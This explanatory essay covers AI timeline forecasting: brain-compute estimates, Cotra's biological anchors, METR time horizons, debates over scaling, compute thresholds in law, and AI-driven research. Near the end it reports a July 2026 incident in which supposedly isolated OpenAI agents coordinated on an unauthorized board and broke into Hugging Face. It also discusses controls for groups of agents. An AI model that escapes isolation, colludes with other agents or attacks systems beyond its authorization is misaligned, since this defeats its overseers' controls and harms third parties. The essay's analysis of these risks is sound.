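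Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed grew as his method changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls getting 10^12 in the 1970s by counting switching operations, 10^13 in the 1980s by scaling up the retina by number of neurons, and 10^14 in the 1990s by scaling it up by volume. He checked the last figure against Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of that power and played chess about as well as Kasparov. This result fits his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec found plausible but nobody had measured.

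The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match its performance. He thought 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21.

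| Estimate | Storage | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^9 bits | Probably fast enough already |
| Hillis, 1988 | 10^9 bits, or 10^7 to 10^11 | 10^11 bits read per second |
| Moravec, 1998 | 8 × 10^14 bits | 10^14 instructions per second |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | No estimate | 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second |

Moravec's storage figure is about 800,000 times Hillis's, mainly because Moravec counted how much the synapses could hold, while Hillis counted how much a person stores in them.

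### What did parity without intelligence refute?

Computers have passed most of these marks. Carlsmith lists a processor that sold for about $10,000 in 2020 and performs 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's figure for a brain. The fastest supercomputers exceed 10^18, above the top of Carlsmith's range. GPT-3 could hold about 6 × 10^11 bits if it stores 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate that Morris and colleagues measured in much smaller models. That is 15 times the most that Hillis's 20-year-old could have memorized, yet GPT-3 is not as generally intelligent as a person.

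Storage can still be a problem in detailed brain simulations. Carlsmith mentions a researcher whose simulation needed 10,000 terabytes for its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

None of the four believed that enough hardware produces intelligence by itself. Turing called the problem "mainly one of programming", and Carlsmith made his estimate conditional on the right software. If a computer matches the brain's estimated computing power without being intelligent, then hardware alone isn't enough. Their estimates still might not be too low, because some program that nobody has written might turn a 1988 computer into a good conversationalist.

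It counts more heavily against the expectation that software would soon follow hardware. Moravec thought AI tended to improve as fast as researchers got better computers. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were sufficient and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In an exchange about Moravec's article, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the argument implied that giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up progress (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). The later history of language models is closer to Moravec's view than to McCarthy's, since the largest advances came from companies with very large computers. But those companies also hired many researchers and improved their methods.

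The parity estimates also left out the computation needed for learning. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer fast enough to run a mind may therefore be far too slow to train one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funding organization Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. Many copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains her method.

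She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Since nobody knew, she used six biological reference points, or anchors, and weighted each one.

| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
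| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems did since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

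The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. This is almost immediate when the task is predicting the next word, but might take months when the task is running a business. All else equal, a horizon of a million seconds, or about 12 days, requires a million times as much training as a horizon of one second. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

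The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement went into the medians. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second would perform about 10^24 in 32 years. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. The increase was reasonable, since PaLM did not transform the world even though Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train it, more than the unadjusted figure.

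Cotra then estimated when someone could pay for the training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit, and that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her combined estimates gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

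In a 2022 post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved her median to 2040. Her most important reason was a lower bar for "transformative". She had pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because that would speed up everything else. Much of the change therefore came from redefining the target rather than new measurements of computation.

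### Can a brain constrain an unknown algorithm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was flawed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach that a steady rate of "algorithmic progress" could not represent. The number of operations a brain performs depends on its algorithm, and a different algorithm might need far fewer or far more. In chess, for example, someone who knew about exhaustive search but not pruning could overestimate the computation needed to look eight half-moves ahead by a factor of 750,000.

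That person would still be right that the larger amount of work was enough, and defenders of the anchors can make the same argument. Epoch AI calls Cotra's date a "soft upper bound" because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, and a cleverer method would produce it sooner.

The bound is soft, partly because it assumes that developers can find the right program with that much computation. The evolution anchor counts only the animals' nervous systems, and simulating the world they evolved in might take many times more computation. Brains also face limits that machines don't. One commenter on Cotra's 2022 post argued that an animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Among language models, Chinchilla, trained on more text, did better than the larger Gopher. Evolution may therefore have made brains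 larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful. If so, brain size is a poor guide to the size of a suitable network.

Events since 2020 have mostly supported Cotra's premise but not her date. Astral Codex Ten cites John Crox's analysis of effective compute, which is computation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's later version of it had implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was about 10.7-fold. The forecasts were close on spending and hardware prices. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the predicted 30%.

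Cotra had said she spent the least time on that part. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the computation required halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because progress on a narrow, well-defined test might not carry over to a transformative model. Her caution explains part of the error. Astral Codex Ten attributes much of the rest to the test, because matching an old image network leaves less room for improvement than pushing the best models further.

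The forecast depends heavily on this one rate. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34. Closing that gap takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or 11 years at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's median was later still, partly because she expected spending growth to slow after 2025.) When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result.

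The change of approach Yudkowsky expected hasn't clearly happened. Astral Codex Ten counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a bend in the trend rather than a new paradigm, though that depends partly on what one calls a paradigm. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He therefore expected AI to arrive before Cotra's date whichever methods produced it, and on that he now looks right, though the AI they were forecasting has not yet been built.

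### Extrapolating results instead of inputs

Many forecasters now extrapolate what AI systems achieve instead of the resources that go into them. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

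Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

| Model | Time horizon | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours | Not shown |
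| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No figure available | 167 |

The first two horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 trend analysis.

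Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. That would happen in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, about May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and January 2028 if it returns to the longer average. Requiring more reliability delays the date further. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put an 80% success rate on month-long tasks four years away, with doublings every 170 days.

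Forecasters can use these methods without working out how much of the progress came from computation, algorithms or data. This is an advantage because nobody can work that out exactly. But a forecaster who ignores the causes can't tell when a trend will break. Suppose horizons double three times a year, and two of those doublings depend on growth in computation. If that growth stopped, the doubling time would rise from four months to twelve, and nobody could have predicted the change from the earlier curve alone. A new method could speed up the trend just as unexpectedly.

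The measurements have other faults. On its May 2026 page on time horizons, METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to test the best models properly. A single time horizon also hides differences between kinds of work. A 2026 post by Redwood Research is titled *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, but a model that can do very large software jobs whose results are easy to check may still fail at shorter jobs that need judgement. The index would reach 200 in early 2029 if it rose 14 points a year, but nobody knows what a system with that score could do.

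Even people who work closely with the data can still underestimate AI progress. On 14 January, Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026. Within about two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

### A forecast from programmers' productivity

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to rely on time horizons to predict an "Automated Coder". A company has one when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) therefore gave most weight to another measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

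In the simplest version, the gain above normal speed doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other figures the group cites give quite different dates.

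| Source of the starting figure | Speed-up now | Doubling time | Date of a 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 2-fold | 5 months | May 2028 |
| Highest figure from a METR study | 1.2-fold | 5 months (Kokotajlo's) | May 2029 |
| Survey of Anthropic employees | 4-fold | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

METR thinks its study understated how much AI helps programmers today, because people who expected it to help were less likely to take part, while Anthropic's employees may overstate it. Still, this disagreement moves the forecast date by two years.

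Kokotajlo was struck that he got about the same date from time horizons, productivity and company revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The group also found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. All its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

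### Why do current forecasts differ by twenty years?

The newest forecasts run from 2028 to about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Metaculus dates come from the forecasting site's July 2026 question list.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
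|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company prefers AI to all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 |
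| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Kokotajlo's date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved it earlier, from late 2029. The August update made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Forecasts also vary widely within the group. Brendan, another of its forecasters, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

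Definitions account for much of the gap. Forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are four years apart, although similar numbers of people answered them. The institute's definition is stricter than Kokotajlo's, since it requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those where results are hard to check. Its medians also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert considers 80% likely. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their median would be later than 2050 without that condition.

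Definitions can't explain the whole gap, because even the superforecasters' date puts general competence about 19 years after the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project expects AI that automates coding to speed up AI research, which would bring general competence much sooner. Anyone who expects a long delay must think research would still need something else, such as more computation for experiments, real-world data that is slow to collect, or better judgement about what to try. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to doubt the later dates, though faster progress on tests doesn't show how soon AI will be able to do every job.

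Beliefs about computation affect how a forecast spreads probability over time, as well as the date it predicts. In 2022, Cotra put 15 percentage points of probability on 2036 to 2040 but only 10 on all of the 2040s. She reasoned that spending was rising quickly from a low level and could not keep rising at that rate. If AI progress depends mainly on computation, the chance of a breakthrough is highest while spending grows fastest and falls afterwards. Redwood Research similarly expected growth in computation to start slowing around 2029.

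If the field lacks an idea, as Deutsch thinks, there is no reason to expect that pattern. The idea could come next year or in fifty years, and more data centres would help only by giving researchers more chances to find it. Astral Codex Ten observes that very late dates now come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail.

A slowdown in spending would help distinguish these views. If horizons kept doubling every four months while training computation levelled off, better methods would have to be causing most of the improvement. If progress slowed in step with computation, Cotra's emphasis on computation would look right even though her date was wrong.

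## What does this change about building advanced AI and making it safe?

AI companies have to decide what to build before anyone knows whether computation or ideas matter more. Most large developers are still scaling up language models and training them further by reinforcement learning. Several well-known researchers think this approach leaves out something essential, but they disagree about what it is. They include former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, so the disagreement is largely about what intelligence is.

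| Bet | What is missing | What result would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with reinforcement learning (most large developers) | Nothing fundamental, only more computation, data and training tasks | Models trained by today's methods keep improving at work that nobody trained them to do |
| World models (LeCun) | The ability to predict the physical consequences of actions, and lasting memory | A world model learns new physical tasks that a language model can't learn from the same data and computation |
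| Learning from little experience (Sutskever) | A learning method that generalizes as well as people do | A new model matches an older one after training on a small fraction of the data |
| Hybrids (Marcus) | Explicit rules and specialized parts | A hybrid solves many kinds of unfamiliar problem that an equally large network alone can't |

### One model and more computation

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected the rest within a couple of years, according to R&D World. He wants one kind of model to handle speech, images and text. His forecast depends on the qualified capacity claim, that a general learning method becomes more intelligent with more computation and experience. The best evidence for that claim is that models built this way were still improving in 2026.

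In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus points to a costly Meta model that fell short of Mark Zuckerberg's hopes, and to Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right first time around". These cases show that money and chips don't guarantee a leading model. They are weak evidence that scaling has stopped improving models, because other companies got much better results in the same year with the same broad approach. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different memory system, which is a better argument against relying on scale alone.

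Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said he would bet that someone will find a design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that today's methods won't reach AGI, but Altman may just expect a more efficient route. Gundlach estimates that switching to the transformer was worth a 352-fold increase in computation. Any company would want another gain of that size, even if it thought its existing methods would eventually succeed.

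### Predicting the world instead of the next word

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). He considers language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He objects to what they learn to predict. A language model chooses the next token from a fixed list, but a video contains details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. AMI argues that methods that try to generate every detail work poorly on such data.

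LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network converts the current scene into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a later scene. Training compares the predicted list with the real one, not the pixels, so the system can discard the leaves and keep the approaching car. Training also has to stop the first network from giving every scene the same list, which would make prediction perfect but useless. If the predictor also receives a proposed action, the system can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Discarding the leaves while keeping the car is an example of coarse-graining, which Krakauer and colleagues look for inside language models and which engineers make the goal of training in JEPA.

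The approach has had some success. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command, though Transformer reports that planning with such models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. AMI had set no date for its first world model when it raised its money, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

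Language models have become better at some of the things LeCun said they lacked. By March 2026, one could complete software tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours, which requires some planning. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting and observing the results. LeCun accepts that language models are good at writing code but denies that this leads to human-level intelligence. Code and simple games are much more orderly than a kitchen or a street, so these results don't refute his claim about the physical world. But they make "dead end" seem too strong, and LeCun himself sometimes makes a weaker claim. In June 2026 he described better language models as one possible path, but a slow one, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

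### Learning from less experience

A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles per hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. The comparison exaggerates the difference in how much practice people and cars need, because much of Waymo's mileage came after its cars could already drive, and the company wants them to be safer than a new driver. Language shows a similar gap. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would reach about 164 million by the age of 15, and the training text for the language model Chinchilla was several thousand times as long.

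Sutskever thinks this gap is the main problem. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said today's models resemble the first student, which would explain why they do well on tests but still make basic mistakes at work. He expected models 100 times larger to be different, but not to transform everything.

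Sutskever infers that people have a better general learning method because they learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution can't have prepared them specifically for those. He accepts that people start with a great deal of evolved knowledge for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. He won't describe his ideas for a better learning method, so outsiders can't judge them. He also allows that nerve cells may compute more than scientists think. If they do, part of the human advantage he attributes to a missing principle would come from computation, which the capacity claim can explain.

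Astra's results weaken Sutskever's case. With its full memory system, Astra usually needed fewer actions than a typical person in the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a language model can learn some new tasks from very little experience. He could answer that Astra had already done the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in training. He needs a model that requires far less data from the start, and nobody has shown one that is also competitive with the best models.

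### Rules and separate parts

Marcus holds that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that language models imitate only one of them. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and models of the world. In a simple hybrid, a network might read a word problem and pass the sum to an ordinary program, which adds numbers of any length correctly. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a hybrid that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. It is extremely useful to biologists, but it can't do anything other than predict these structures, so it doesn't show that hybrids lead to general intelligence. Marcus has said that general intelligence might be the wrong goal for now.

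Hand-built knowledge still often fails when the task changes, as the harness built for Claude Opus 4.6 did on an unfamiliar game. Networks can also acquire rules without a programmer writing them, as Nanda's did for modular addition. But many language models now write and run programs, which are explicit rules. Marcus can call such a system a hybrid, while Brockman can call it a general model that learned to use a tool. To decide between them, researchers would have to find out whether the rules that improved the system's performance came from people or from training.

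R&D World reports that Sutton has praised Marcus for his criticism of language models. Sutton opposed building human knowledge into AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, so he can share Marcus's doubts without accepting his remedy.

### How has the 2025 survey aged?

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey that sceptics still cite. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes scaling up as adding more computing power and data to current models. But the survey question covers every current approach, including those that aren't language models, and doesn't define "scaling up".

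The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly academics and about 20% were students (AAAI, 2025). Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may represent far fewer than 475 people. Many respondents also shared Marcus's view. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

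The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports on a study which found that AI systems at the time struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, and had no structured memory of events. The criticism of planning is now the most outdated, because METR's time horizons have grown so much since then. Memory has improved too, at least within a task. Continuous learning remains a weakness because a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, though it can take notes while it works.

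The prediction is hard to score. People don't agree that AGI exists yet, so the majority could still be right. Developers have also greatly expanded reinforcement learning since the survey, and it isn't clear whether that counts as scaling up an approach from early 2025 or as a new one.

### Could many limited agents make one general intelligence?

All four bets are usually about a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI might instead appear first in a network of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI". It is the emergence claim applied to agents instead of nerve cells.

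In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write and run code that analyses trends, then combines the results. None of them could have produced the report alone. The researchers expect economics to favour such networks because the largest model costs too much for most jobs and a cheap specialist is often good enough. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find one another. The network's abilities might grow slowly, or jump when someone introduces a better system for assigning work.

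The financial report is closer to ordinary division of labour than to emergence in Bedau's sense, since anyone who knew the four agents' skills could predict the outcome. A stronger case of emergence would be a group whose members interact in ways nobody planned. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone arranging it, but these figures don't establish whether the group achieved something that one agent couldn't have.

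Tomašev and colleagues offer arguments for their hypothesis but no experiment. They argued partly that individual agents were too limited, with most models' time horizons below three hours. The best single models have since far exceeded that, which reduces the need to divide work among agents. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so adding copies may not help, just as repeated attempts did not help the Pythia models with competition programming. Combining agents with different tools or training might work better.

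The researchers propose looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many domains. A fair test would give the best single agent the same tools and total computation as the whole network. Otherwise, the network might do better just because it used more computation.

### Testing what nobody designed

Hillis didn't understand in detail how his evolved sorting programs worked, and developers are in a similar position with large models. They choose the design, the data and what to reward, but training sets the parameters. Developers have no written list of rules to inspect, so they have to test the model's behaviour after training and study its internals. According to TechSpot, the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that companies invested heavily in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results.

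Testing can't rule out rare failures. If a model has no dangerous failures in 3,000 independent tests, the testers can be about 95% confident that it fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 uses. A model that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail this way almost 10,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Sutskever suspects that developers often base their training tasks on well-known tests, perhaps without meaning to, which would make scores a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Testers may also not check for an ability that nobody expected.

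The early signs of Nanda's addition circuit suggest that studying a network's internals can help with unexpected abilities, but that network did only one small mathematical task. Researchers know the rules of Othello exactly, yet they still disagree about what the Othello network's internal board does. For a large language model, they don't even have a complete list of what to look for.

AMI Labs hopes to build in more control from the start. Its systems would use a world model to predict the result of each plan and reject any plan that broke a safety rule. LeCun is much less worried than many of his colleagues, and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that extinction doesn't concern him at all. But developers would still have to test the world model, because training produces it too, and the safety check works only if the model predicts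 the harm.

Agents also need testing in groups, because agents that behave well separately might collude or fail to coordinate. Tomašev and colleagues propose confining groups of agents to a closed market, with controlled access to outside data and human approval before their actions affect the real world. They recommend several layers of protection because no single layer is likely to be enough. The July attack supports that advice, because supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate.

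### Laws that count computation

Some governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter reaches the European threshold at about 290 billion parameters and the Californian one at about 910 billion.

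As methods improve, a fixed threshold on training computation covers fewer of the models that have a given ability. If the computation needed for an ability falls to a third every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in just over two years. If it falls to a tenth every year, the same drop will take one year. Ranking models by training computation can also put them in the wrong order of ability, as it probably would with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Training totals leave out whatever a model gains afterwards from longer reasoning, repeated attempts or better memory. A network of agents could be very capable even if every model in it were below the threshold.

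The main argument for these thresholds is that developers can calculate training compute in advance. A company knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it plans to use, and a regulator can check the plan against the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second will reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and by the time training ends, the company may already be using it internally. Records of computer purchases and electricity use are also harder to manipulate than test scores.

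The laws also address some of the thresholds' weaknesses. The European Commission can apply the rules to a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model isn't dangerous. The AI Act's introductory text counts computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating training data, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither total includes the computation a finished model uses to answer its users. The thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but regulators need capability tests to find small models that are dangerous and large ones that aren't.

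### Can AI speed up AI research without more chips?

If AI systems can do AI research, they might improve their successors much faster than people could. How much faster depends on what holds research back. Suppose a project takes ten days, with six days of thinking and programming and four days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 days, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the experiments would still take four days, so research could go only 2.5 times as fast. To go faster than that, AI would also have to find ideas that need fewer or smaller experiments.

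Sutskever thinks ideas are now scarcer than computation. He told Patel that AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, and he considers that enough because its rivals use much of their computation to serve customers.

Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, and that the transformer won people over only as researchers tested it at larger and larger scales. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues partly support both men. The transformer already beat the LSTM in small models, so a cheap experiment could have shown that it was promising, but not how much its advantage would grow. A method with no advantage at small scale would look like a failure in such an experiment,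 even if it would do better at large scale.

The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether computation limits AI companies. Meta and xAI had enormous computers and still disappointed their owners, which suggests that ideas or organization held them back. But OpenAI scaled back its video generator, Sora, partly because limited computation made it hard to develop two different kinds of model, according to R&D World.

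Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. If a shortage of labour had been the main limit on AI progress, this added labour should have sped it up. Yet Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, or about 16 a year, close to the earlier trend of 14 a year. This is only weak evidence that something else is the main limit, because most of the change at Anthropic was recent and a new model takes months to develop.

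Current agents may also be better at carrying out experiments than at judging what the results are worth. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. These two cases fit that view, but they can't establish a general rule.

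The answer also affects how much warning governments would get of a sudden acceleration in AI progress. If research needs ever more computation, a company would first have to build new data centres, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If better ideas are enough, the company could speed up with the chips it already has, and a regulator who watched only hardware might not notice until the new models were finished.
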